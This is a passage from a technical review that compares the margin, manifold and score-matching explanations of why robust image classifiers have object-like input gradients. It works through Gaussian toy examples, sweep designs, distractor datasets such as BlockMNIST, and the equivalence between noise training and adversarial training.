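| 0 | (1, 10, 100) | 99.0% | 0.030 | 95.8% |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.91, 0.10) | 0.6% | 0.776 | 86.3% |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.10, 0.01) | 0.04% | 1.000 | 84.6% |

The third column is the relevant one for the manifold account. The data barely vary along the finest coordinate, so that coordinate serves as an off-manifold direction, and the column gives the off-manifold fraction of the gradient as Srinivas and colleagues define it. This fraction falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

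A supporter of the margin account would look at the fourth. The margin at the class mean grows more than thirtyfold and ends close to its maximum of 1.005, the length of $\mu$. The classifier is linear and has no bias, so the margin equals the image alignment, and the gradient at $t = 1$ is nearly parallel to the class mean.

In the score-matching account, the scores of the two noisy classes are $-(S+tI)^{-1}(x - \mu)$ and $-(S+tI)^{-1}(x + \mu)$. Their difference is $2w$, which is the class-difference gradient, for every $t$. At $t = 0$, 99% of the squared gradient is in the finest coordinate, so matching the scores of clean data does not make a gradient smooth. The gradient becomes smoother because it matches the scores of noisier data.

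A researcher would normally compare every network with one fixed reference. If the reference is the difference between the scores at a noise variance of 0.25, its cosine similarity to the gradient is 0.10 at $t = 0$, 0.94 at $t = 0.1$, 1 at $t = 0.25$ and 0.97 at $t = 1$. The similarity can thus rise and then decline, as in the three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues describe, merely because the training noise has passed the noise level of the reference. The decline is slight in this example, and the similarity stays at or above 0.94 as $t$ increases further.

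Gradient ascent also improves. Suppose it starts at $-\mu$ and moves along $w$ for 2.01, the distance between the class means. With $t = 0$ the path ends at $(-0.98, 0.10, 1.99)$. The coarse coordinate has hardly changed, and the finest is 198 standard deviations from the target class mean. With $t = 1$ the path ends at $(0.97, 0.29, 0.03)$, within two standard deviations of that mean in every coordinate. In this linear setting, a large margin for both classes produces a gradient that points from one class to the other, but the margin account does not imply this for a deep network.

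In this example, the noise variance determines $w$, and $w$ determines the off-manifold fraction, the margin and the similarity to the reference, so it would be a mistake to ask which of these three changes improved the gradient. Euclidean adversarial training of a linear classifier gives a gradient of the same form, so switching to it would not separate the causes here.

The example is not evidence about deep networks, whose gradients change from image to image. It also makes the finest coordinate as informative as the others, so any suppression of it reduces accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues, however, found a range of training strengths over which the off-manifold response fell while accuracy stayed high, which suggests that much of what their networks suppressed contributed little to classification.

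### Why sweeps over training strength cannot choose

Much of the evidence for the accounts comes from sweeps, in which a researcher trains one architecture at several strengths of a robustness term, measures a proposed cause in each network, and compares it with a measure of alignment. Etmann et al. and Srinivas et al. both used this design, and both found that the proposed cause and measured alignment rose together over part or all of the range.

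Apart from random variation, the networks in a sweep differ only in training strength. Any two quantities that rise steadily with training strength will rank the networks in the same order, whether or not either affects the other. If the three classifiers in the example were the networks in a study, both the margin and the share of the gradient along the manifold would have a perfect rank correlation with the smoothness of the gradient. The study would seem to support whichever of the two it measured.

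Gradient size and sparsity could also explain why robust classifiers have object-like gradients. When Lunk and colleagues trained with larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the gradients became sparser and their summed absolute values fell. Both properties changed even at small budgets that left accuracy close to that of standard training. In a sweep over budgets, an effect attributed to any of the other proposed causes could therefore be due to gradient size or sparsity.

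Training more copies of each network makes the trend more certain but does not clarify its cause. Lunk and colleagues used five random seeds on CIFAR-10, and the spread between them was hardly visible. Statistical adjustment helps little either, because estimating the effect of margin with the off-manifold fraction held constant requires networks with similar off-manifold fractions and different margins, and a single sweep produces almost none.

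Collections of different models, such as the one Salvatore and colleagues examined, vary in more ways. But the same problem remains if the more robust networks in a collection also tend to have larger margins and smoother gradients. Differences in architecture add another problem, because architecture also affects the gradient's frequencies.

The three-coordinate data allow a better comparison, in which one proposed cause stays fixed while another changes. A classifier with gradient direction $(0.770, 0, 0.638)$ has the same margin at the class mean, 0.776, as the classifier trained with $t = 0.1$. But 41% of its squared gradient is in the finest coordinate, compared with 0.6% for the one trained with noise. No level of training noise produces the first classifier, so a sweep over noise levels would miss it. Two image networks with equal margins but gradients that differ like this would test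 the margin account directly.

Changing a second setting can have the same effect. Lunk and colleagues used the same type of perturbation throughout their sweep over $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so they needed separate experiments with Euclidean perturbations to show that the type mattered. They also varied weight decay, and stronger decay did not increase Hoyer sparsity.

A sweep can still provide evidence against an account if the proposed cause and the alignment stop changing together. This happened with margin and image alignment on MNIST, and with robustness and similarity to the score in the excessive regime. These parts of a sweep are more informative than the part where every curve rises.

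### Where the accounts part

The accounts make different predictions, or at least allow different outcomes, in five kinds of case:

- Individual logits: only the strong form of the score-matching account predicts the gradient of a single logit, since margins and class probabilities depend on differences between logits.
- Distractors: an image's score and its image alignment both include the background, whereas a gradient on the signal manifold leaves out any background that is irrelevant to the class.
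- Very strong training: margins can keep growing after a network has stopped responding to the image as a Bayes-optimal classifier would.
- Noise level and perturbation norm: the score depends on how much noise the data contain, while the margin depends on how one measures distance.
- Direct interventions: researchers can train for one property and watch the others, as Srinivas and Fleuret did with score matching and Ganz and colleagues did with perceptual alignment.

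## Single logits, class differences and distractors

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it leaves part of every logit gradient undetermined. Each logit gradient splits exactly into two terms:

$$\nabla f_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \big(\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j\big) + \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \nabla f_j$$

The classifier's probabilities fix the first term but not the second, which is the average of all the logit gradients. The strong score-matching claim, that each logit gradient equals the score of its class, holds only if this average equals the average of the class scores. Nothing in the classification task makes the two averages equal.

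A researcher could test this with two comparisons on the same robust network. The first compares class-difference gradients with differences between class scores, and the second compares the common part with the average score. If both match, training has somehow fixed the common part, which is the strong claim. If only the differences match, either the weak claim or the manifold account's argument from Bayes-optimal classifiers is enough to explain the result. If neither matches, both score-matching claims fail, although the gradients could still lie along the data manifold.

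A simpler check compares the gradients of different logits on the same image, without estimating the score. Ganz and colleagues note that at low noise levels the score of one class is almost identical to the score of all images together. If the strong claim is right, a robust network's gradients for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph should therefore be nearly the same, with the common part making up most of both. A common part much shorter than the individual logit gradients would be evidence against the strong claim at those noise levels.

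### The reference for class differences

Bayes' rule gives the correct reference as a difference of two scores:

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

A diffusion model trained with class labels estimates the first term on the right, and one trained without labels estimates the second. The network's counterpart to the left-hand side is $\nabla f_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, the negative of the loss gradient.

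The unconditional score is an average of the class scores, weighted by the probability of each class given the image. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) derives this by differentiating $p(x) = \sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)$. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that when the classes are few and their frequencies are known, this relation can replace a separately trained unconditional model. The separate model is safer for testing a classifier, because the scores alone do not give the weights. Taking the weights from the classifier under test would make the reference depend on that classifier.

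When a photograph is almost certainly a cat, the difference between the class-conditional and unconditional scores shrinks toward zero, and what remains may be little more than the diffusion models' errors. Comparing $\nabla f_{\text{cat}} - \nabla f_{\text{dog}}$ with the cat score minus the dog score avoids this shrinkage and needs only a class-conditional model.

In terms of denoising, the reference is the difference between a denoiser that knows the class and one that does not. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, interpret a classifier's gradient as the details that a denoiser recovers once it has the class label, so a robust classifier corresponds to a denoiser that, at low noise, mostly ignores a label that contradicts the image. Their network cannot test whether ordinary robust training produces such gradients, because its classifier gradient equals its difference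 of denoisers by construction. It represents the joint density of noisy images and labels, and they trained it both to classify and to denoise.

### Comparisons so far

Srinivas and colleagues used a single score in place of the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. That is a reasonable choice for testing the manifold account, but it omits the subtraction of one score from another.

For their main CIFAR-10 results, they paired the sum of all the logit gradients with the unconditional score, and they describe this pairing as following from their theory. The sum should have been weighted, however, because differentiating the log of the image density that the logits imply gives

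$$\nabla \log q(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla f_j(x)$$

If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90 to cat, 0.08 to dog and 0.02 to truck, the cat gradient should receive 90% of the weight, but a plain sum weights all three gradients equally. For the one-dimensional classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$, the plain sum of the gradients is zero everywhere, while the probability-weighted sum at $x = 3$ is 0.995.

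The plain sum may not reflect anything the network learned about the common part. Cross-entropy training tends to preserve the random initial sum of the last layer's weight vectors, so the summed logit gradient of a noise-trained or adversarially trained network could be the gradient of an arbitrary combination of features. If so, its growing similarity to the score would suggest that robust training makes the features in general respond to smoother, more image-like patterns, but would not show that training had given the common part the value the strong claim requires.

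Srinivas and colleagues compared the predicted class's logit gradient with its class score on ImageNet, which comes closer to the strong claim. But they did not compare the same gradients with a difference of scores, so it is unknown which of the two fits better.

Other work uses the difference without measuring whether robust classifiers match it. Ganz and colleagues subtracted an unconditional score from a class-conditional one to get target gradients, then trained each logit gradient to point in the same direction as its target. If the logit gradients equalled these targets, their probability-weighted sum would be zero, and the implied density of images would be flat. The common part of these targets therefore contradicts the strong claim, so successful training on them could not support that claim.

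The difference also appears in classifier guidance, which steers a diffusion model towards a class by adding $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ to its score. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one, arguing that cross-entropy training does not ensure reliable input gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* adopts the same idea. Better pictures from a robust classifier would be only indirect evidence that its gradient matches the difference of scores, since a gradient can add recognisable features of a class without doing so. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that on photographs of faces, a robust classifier's gradients were much less sensitive across the steps of the diffusion process than a non-robust classifier's. This shows that the gradients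 are more stable, but not that they are correct.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a robust classifier's class-difference gradients and differences of scores. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (2022) is the closest work, though it concerns generation rather than robustness. In it, Chao, Sun and colleagues argue that the usual training objectives for guiding classifiers can produce scores that deviate from the true ones, and they propose training the classifier's gradients directly to correct this.

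### A distractor in the Gaussian example

Distractors offer another way to tell a score from a difference of scores. Take the three-coordinate Gaussian example and add a fourth coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. It varies from image to image but is independent of the label and of the other coordinates. Consider an image of the positive class that sits at the class mean in the first three coordinates and has the value 2 in the fourth. With training noise of variance $t = 0.1$, the two vectors are

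| | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the positive class | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.82 |
| Class-difference gradient | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.20 | 0 |

The score's last entry is $-2/1.1$, because values nearer 0 are more typical than 2. The negative class's score has the same entry, so it cancels from the difference. At this image, the best possible classifier's class-difference gradient is therefore perpendicular to the single score, and comparing the two would give a cosine similarity of zero, even though the gradient equals the difference of scores.

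The margin account is less definite here. Giving the fourth coordinate a weight of 0.91 in the linear classifier raises the margin at this image from 0.78 to 1.79, but the classifier then gets the label wrong when the fourth coordinate is −2. A linear classifier with good margins across the dataset therefore ignores the distractor. But a deep network can have a different gradient at every image. Walker and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each logit gradient at a training image is a multiple of that image, including the background.

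### Ranking pixels by their gradients

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful for classification. They ranked each image's pixels by the absolute value of the predicted class's logit gradient. They then made one dataset that kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and another that kept only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero, and trained new networks on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy on the first dataset minus the accuracy on the second. A random ranking scores zero on average.

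The results for standard networks depended on the dataset. Small fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but did no better than random rankings on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, standard ResNets had negative scores when $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had clearly better scores on all four datasets, and larger training radii raised the scores further. The advantage held for other architectures on CIFAR-10. With 20% of pixels kept, three standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while their adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

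Shah and colleagues repeated the test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet and found the same pattern. The common part of the logit gradients cancels from the loss gradient, so the robust networks' advantage does not depend on it. This result does not contradict the strong claim, but it shows that the claim is not needed to explain the DiffROAR results.

The measure cannot separate the accounts much further, because each of them allows large gradients on the object. Another weakness is that even a retrained network may be able to guess the class from the shape of the deleted region, since the positions of the deleted pixels depend on the image. Shah and colleagues found the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but noise can still reveal where the gaps are.

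### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the pixels that matter are known in advance. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square patch crossed by diagonal lines, which carries no information about the label. The digit is on top in half of the images.

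Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the patch's pixels to zero changed almost no predictions. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted the patch's block as well as the digit's, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Other pairs of digits, and a version with all ten, gave the same result.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to feature leakage, in which the gradient at one image also marks places where other images have their digits. They checked this with a version of the data in which the digit is always on top, and the standard networks' gradients did not mark the patch. Leakage also explains how a network can be unaffected by the removal of the patch and still have a large gradient there. Blanking the patch removes nothing the network uses, but drawing strokes of a 1 there would add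 something it does use.

This rules out the form of the margin account in which robust gradients resemble the whole image, because the patch would then appear in them. The part of the account about distance could still be right, since the smallest change that moves the image into the other class can still be a change to the digit.

The other accounts all pass this test because the patch is the same in every image. Any change to the patch in place moves the image off the data manifold, so the data-manifold and signal-manifold accounts both predict a blank block. The strong score-matching claim predicts one too, despite the rule that distractors have non-zero scores. A good denoiser has nothing to correct in a clean copy of a constant patch, so the score there is zero. The distractor in the Gaussian example has a non-zero score only because it varies.

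BlockMNIST supports the manifold account's description of standard networks. An image with parts of a digit drawn over the patch never occurs in the data, so leakage is a response to off-manifold changes. The leaked gradient can also contain digit-like features, so a gradient can resemble an object without lying along the data manifold.

### Why standard networks leak

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. Each image consists of $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a signal $y u^*$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u^*$ is a fixed vector. Every block also contains a little noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise. The classifier $f$ is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Earlier work shows that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which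 maximises the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the images $x$ for parameters of a fixed size.

Their Theorem 1 states that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length in every block of the first half and is zero in every block of the second half. The gradient thus shows where a signal could be, but not where it is in the given image. Because the gradient is zero in blocks that never carry a signal, even standard training removes a distractor with a fixed position from the gradient in this setting.

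The margin in this theorem is measured in the network's output, and it can differ widely from distance in pixel space, as in a case that Shah and colleagues also tested. Each image has ten blocks of one number each, with no noise and $u^* = 1$, so it is all zeros except for a 1 or −1 in one of the first five places. The leaking classifier's gradient is proportional to $(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$, and changing each of the first five numbers by 0.2 can bring an image to the boundary. A classifier that responds to a coordinate only when its absolute value exceeds 0.5 withstands any change smaller than 0.5 per coordinate. No classifier can do better, because changes of 0.5 can make a positive and a negative image identical. At an unperturbed image, only the coordinate with the signal passes the threshold, so this classifier's gradient is nonzero only at that coordinate.

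In the experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks against changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate. The leaking solution cannot withstand changes that large, and the trained networks' gradients highlighted the correct coordinate. The margin account explains this case well. Larger distances to the boundary require the network to stop leaking, and the image alignment rises from 0.45 to its maximum of 1. But the image contains only the signal, so a gradient that copies the image is the same as one that picks out the signal.

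Shah and colleagues' theory of adversarial training consists only of a conjecture about the max-margin classifier and a lemma showing that the conjectured classifier has the right gradient. The conjecture puts the threshold at one third for a training radius close to 0.5, but with five possible signal positions, a perturbation of that size reverses the classifier's output. Moving the threshold to one half corrects this without changing the lemma's conclusion.

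### A letter beside the digit

Srinivas and colleagues used a similar dataset to test whether robust networks respond less to distractors. Each image contains an MNIST digit and a letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how well a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet18 withstood the noise in each case.

The standard network was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. The result is therefore about the size of the difference, since any account in which the classifier relies on the digit would predict a difference in this direction.

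Srinivas and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that robust gradients lie on the signal manifold rather than the data manifold. But the experiment cannot separate the two, because the letter is constant, like the patch in BlockMNIST, so adding noise to it moves the image off both manifolds.

The experiment could count against the strong score-matching claim, depending on whether the measured outputs were logits or probabilities. Noise on a letter that never varies makes an image much less probable in every class, so logits that tracked the log density would respond strongly to the noise. If the outputs were logits, their relative insensitivity to the letter contradicts the strong claim. If they were probabilities, as the paper's notation suggests, the drop in density cancels across classes and the result has no bearing on the claim.

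### A distractor that varies

A small change to either dataset would make it more informative. The letter could vary in brightness and thickness, independently of the digit and its label, and the researcher could then measure the gradient at clean images. The readings of the three accounts would predict different things in the letter's pixels:

| Reading | Logit gradient | Class-difference gradient |
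|---|---|---|
| Gradients resemble the whole image | letter appears | letter appears |
| Gradients lie along the data manifold | letter may appear | letter may appear |
| Gradients lie along the signal manifold | blank | blank |
| Strong score-matching claim | letter appears | blank |
| Weak score-matching claim | not determined | blank |

Backgrounds in photographs already vary, but they often help predict the label, so a gradient that includes some background is hard to interpret. The researcher can control how an artificial letter relates to the label. The most informative result would be a letter that appears in each logit gradient with the sign and size of its score and disappears when one logit gradient is subtracted from another, because only the strong claim predicts that combination.

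## Noise-trained against adversarially trained models

Noise training and adversarial training can produce networks with equally large margins, so comparing the gradients of two such networks could show whether the training method matters. If margin alone determines how well gradients align with images, both networks' gradients should align equally well. The score-matching account predicts more about noise training, because the noise has a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and each noise level has its own score.

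### A prediction about noise levels

If a classifier trained with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ outputs the true class probabilities for noisy images, the denoising identity implies that its class-difference gradient at a noisy image equals the difference between the two class scores at that $\sigma$. A diffusion model can estimate scores at many noise levels, so a researcher can train classifiers at several values of $\sigma$ and compare each classifier's gradients with the reference score differences at all of those values. The weak score-matching claim predicts that each classifier will best match the reference at its own training level.

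In the three-coordinate Gaussian example, training with noise variance $t = \sigma^2$ gives the class-difference gradient $2w$, where $w = (S + tI)^{-1}\mu$. The cosine similarities between these gradients and the references are:

| Training variance | Reference at 0.01 | Reference at 0.1 | Reference at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1 |

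Each step in the table changes $\sigma$ by a factor of about three. Real networks and diffusion models both make errors, so an experiment would need noise levels at least this far apart to show the pattern.

The comparison should use noisy images, where the identity holds. A mismatch on clean photographs would be weaker evidence against the claim, but it would still matter because people observe perceptual alignment on them.

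Adversarial training has a radius but no noise level, so the score-matching account does not specify in advance which reference an adversarially trained model's gradients should match. The margin account predicts that both methods produce equal image alignment at equal margins, but not identical gradients, because the margin does not determine most of the gradient's direction. The manifold account also gives the training method no special role, but it would predict equal alignment only when the two networks have the same off-manifold fraction.

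### When a Euclidean attack imitates noise

These predictions differ only if the two methods produce different classifiers, which they do not in the Gaussian example. Suppose the attacker can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to $e$. Against a linear classifier, the most damaging move is $-e\,w/\|w\|$ for every positive image and $+e\,w/\|w\|$ for every negative one. Because each class shifts by a constant vector, the attacked classes are still Gaussian with covariance $S$, but their means become $\pm(\mu - e\,w/\|w\|)$.

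Training settles when $w$ gives the best classifier for the images that its own attack produces:

$$w = S^{-1}\Big(\mu - e\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)$$

Multiplying by $S$ and collecting the terms in $w$ gives

$$w = (S + tI)^{-1}\mu, \qquad t = \frac{e}{\|w\|}$$

This is the noise-trained solution. Noise increases the variance of each class, while the attack moves the class means together, and the resulting weights are the same. For $t = 0.1$, $w$ has length 1.29, so the matching radius is 0.129. For $t = 1$ the length and the radius are both 0.51. The first case works out as follows:

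| | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Variance with noise, $t = 0.1$ | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.1001 |
| Mean after attack, $e = 0.129$ | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.00001 |
| Weight from either method | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Every radius below 1.005, the length of $\mu$, corresponds to exactly one noise variance. With the cross-entropy loss, the two linear classifiers also have gradients of the same length and assign the same probabilities to every image. A researcher could therefore match them exactly on accuracy, margin and gradient norm, but would then have no differences left to compare.

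Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that linear classifiers are optimal for this problem among classifiers of any kind. An attacker who shifts each class by a fixed vector $z$ guarantees a certain error rate, and with the best choice of $z$ a linear classifier achieves exactly that rate. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the solution as

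$$w = S^{-1}(\mu - z), \qquad z = \arg\min_{\|z\| \le e}\; (\mu - z)^\top S^{-1} (\mu - z)$$

for an attack bounded in any norm. For a Euclidean attack, the condition for a minimum makes $z$ a positive multiple of $w$. Writing $z = tw$ gives the formula above.

The gradient changes direction because the attack allows equal perturbations in every direction, while the data vary more in some directions than in others. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the shape of the permitted perturbations matches the spread of the data, the same classifier is optimal at every budget. In the example, the gradient would then keep its original direction, $(1, 10, 100)$, however strong the attack. Noise with covariance $tS$ would also leave the direction unchanged, because $(S + tS)^{-1}\mu$ is $S^{-1}\mu$ divided by $1 + t$.

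If the data instead vary equally in every direction, the ordinary classifier is already the most robust to Euclidean attacks. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) reports this for equally common classes, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the same result for attacks smaller than half the distance between the class means. Robust training of either kind therefore smooths the gradient in the example only because fine patterns vary less than coarse ones.

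### Where the equivalence breaks down

With three classes, there may be no noise level at which noise training gives the same classifier as adversarial training. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes on a line, in which the middle class makes up 30% of the data and each outer class 35%. The ordinary classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but the most robust classifier may never predict that class. They also find that the most robust classifier can change abruptly when the problem changes slightly. Under noise training, the middle class's interval instead shrinks continuously to nothing as the noise increases.

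When classes are well separated, the adversarial objective may do little to determine a classifier's gradients. If every image is further than twice the attack radius from all images of other classes, some classifier can withstand every permitted attack, and usually many can. Noise training still has a single best set of class probabilities at every input, because Gaussian noise has no maximum length and so noisy images from every class can occur anywhere. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the pairs of classes they took from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were very well separated under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so photographs may be closer to this case than to overlapping Gaussians.

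Adversarial training can also fall far short of the optimum. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error under Euclidean attack for 2,000 training images from each of two classes, and compared it with the error of trained networks. The gap grew with the attack radius and was largest on CIFAR-10, where training failed to converge above a radius of 1.5. An equivalence between optimal classifiers may therefore not hold for trained networks.

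The linear result suggests a way to choose a reference for an adversarially trained network. Since the class-difference gradient is $g = 2w$, the equivalent noise variance is $t = 2e/\|g\|$. In a deep network, this value would differ from image to image, and it may not be meaningful. If the gradients still matched the reference best at that noise level, Euclidean adversarial training would seem to act much like noise training.

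### Attacks on every pixel

An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move every coordinate by up to $e$. Unlike the Euclidean result, the outcome depends on which coordinates describe the image, so the three coordinates now have to represent pixels rather than patterns. The attacker moves each positive class mean towards zero by $e$. If $e$ is at least as large as the mean, the attacker can make the two classes identical in that coordinate, and the best weight there is zero. For uncorrelated coordinates,

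$$w_i = \frac{\max(\mu_i - e,\, 0)}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the variance of coordinate $i$. Bhagoji and colleagues give this solution for variances of 1 and point out that the attack completely erases features smaller than the budget. Dobriban and colleagues describe it as soft-thresholding the mean. The general formula follows from the theorem of Dan and colleagues, because with uncorrelated coordinates the minimisation separates into one problem per coordinate.

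At $e = 0.05$ the weights are $(0.95, 5, 0)$. The gradient has no component in the finest coordinate, but 96.5% of its squared length is in the second, whose variance is a hundredth of the first's. At $e = 0.005$, about the same share is in the finest coordinate. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can thus make a gradient sparse without moving it to the coordinate in which the data vary most.

Dan and colleagues show how much the type of attack can matter, using two problems with unit variance in all $d$ coordinates and class means of length 6. The mean is spread evenly over the coordinates in the first problem and lies entirely in one coordinate in the second. An ordinary classifier makes almost no errors on either. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $6/\sqrt{d}$ erases the signal in the first problem, so no classifier can beat guessing, but it barely affects the second when $d$ is large. Noise training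 would leave the direction of the gradient unchanged in both.

Returning to the three-coordinate data, the $\ell_\infty$ classifier with $e = 0.05$ has a close counterpart trained with noise of variance 0.01:

| | Noise, $t = 0.01$ | $\ell_\infty$ attack, $e = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w$ | (0.99, 5, 0.99) | (0.95, 5, 0) |
| Accuracy on clean data | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Euclidean margin at the class mean | 0.289 | 0.285 |
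| Length of class-difference gradient | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Squared gradient in the finest coordinate | 3.6% | 0% |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries is $(\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)/(\sqrt{d} - 1)$, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. The standard classifier scores 0.86, higher than either robust classifier, because its gradient lies almost entirely in the finest coordinate.

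This pair could separate the accounts in principle. At the class mean, each model's image alignment equals its margin, and the two models' values are nearly the same, as the margin account predicts. But the noise-trained gradient matches the reference at its own noise level perfectly, while the $\ell_\infty$ gradient's best cosine similarity with the reference at any noise level is 0.986, at a variance of about 0.016. An experiment on real images would need very accurate score estimates to detect such a small difference.

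### The sparsity theorem

Lunk and colleagues offer a more general explanation of sparse gradients. They consider two classes and a ReLU network $f$ with one hidden layer, trained on $n$ images with the objective

$$\widehat{R}_n(f) + \varepsilon_n\, \widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f) + \lambda_n\, R_{\mathrm{WD}}$$

The first term is the average loss on clean images, and the last is weight decay. The middle term penalises how far an attacker with budget $\varepsilon_n$ can raise the output on images labelled 0 or lower it on images labelled 1. This objective is the same as adversarial training for some losses and closely related to it for others.

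In Theorem 1, the number of images and the width of the network go to infinity while $\varepsilon_n$ and $\lambda_n$ go to zero. The rates have to be linked. For example, the width can be $n$ with $\varepsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

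$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\, p(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here $p$ is the data density, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda_n/\varepsilon_n$, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any one-hidden-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, that represents $f$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of absolute values for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the ordinary length for Euclidean attacks. For a linear classifier and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, and the $\|w\|_1$ term tends to make weights exactly zero.

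The extra terms in the theorem affect which classifier is selected only when several tie for the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy, only one function can minimise the expected loss, because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the network's output and the theorem assumes that the data density is positive everywhere. In the Gaussian example, too, the best $\ell_\infty$ classifier approaches the ordinary one, which has no zero weights, as the budget shrinks. Any sparsity in networks trained with cross-entropy must therefore come from budgets that are not vanishingly small, from limited data or from the training process.

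With the absolute-error loss, different predictions can have the same expected loss in regions where both labels are equally likely. Lunk and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a square, where the labels in the central region are random. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks learned boundaries through this region that ran partly parallel to the axes, while those trained against Euclidean attacks learned roughly diagonal ones.

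Their experiments on images agree with the general idea. In networks with 4,096 hidden units trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective in the theorem. In ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, the robust gradients were sparse only in the loose sense that many entries were close to zero, and few were exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, Euclidean adversarial training also lowered the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, but the gradient's Hoyer sparsity fell somewhat at larger radii.

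Lunk and colleagues did not train any networks with noise. For small noise, noise training resembles a penalty on the gradient's squared Euclidean length, so it should affect sparsity about as little as training against Euclidean attacks does. A difference in sparsity between noise-trained networks and networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks could therefore come from the norm rather than from the use of an adversary.

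### Smoothed networks and adversarially trained networks

Kaur and colleagues compared images made with the two kinds of robust network. They started from ImageNet photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and raised the score of a chosen class over 300 steps while staying within a Euclidean distance of 40 of the original. Recognisable features of the target class appeared in the images made with an adversarially trained network and with a smoothed network with $\sigma = 0.5$, but not in those made with a standard network.

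The comparison was by eye and did not match the networks on accuracy or margin. It also changed two things at once, because the smoothed network had noise both in training and at prediction, while the adversarially trained network had neither. Each step for the smoothed network followed the average of the gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a noise vector with $\sigma = 0.5$ is typically about 194 long, nearly five times the total distance the image could move. The experiment therefore tested the noise-trained network's gradients at very noisy images, where the score-matching identity should hold best, but not at clean photographs.

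Averaging over noise limits how steep any classifier can be. Kaur and colleagues restate a result that if any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then passed through $\Phi^{-1}$, the gradient of the result has length at most $1/\sigma$. This holds even for an untrained network. But averaging can remove only the parts of a gradient that differ between noisy copies, so it does not necessarily make the gradient look smoother. In the Gaussian example, the standard classifier's gradient has the same direction at every noisy copy, so its average still points along $(1, 10, 100)$.

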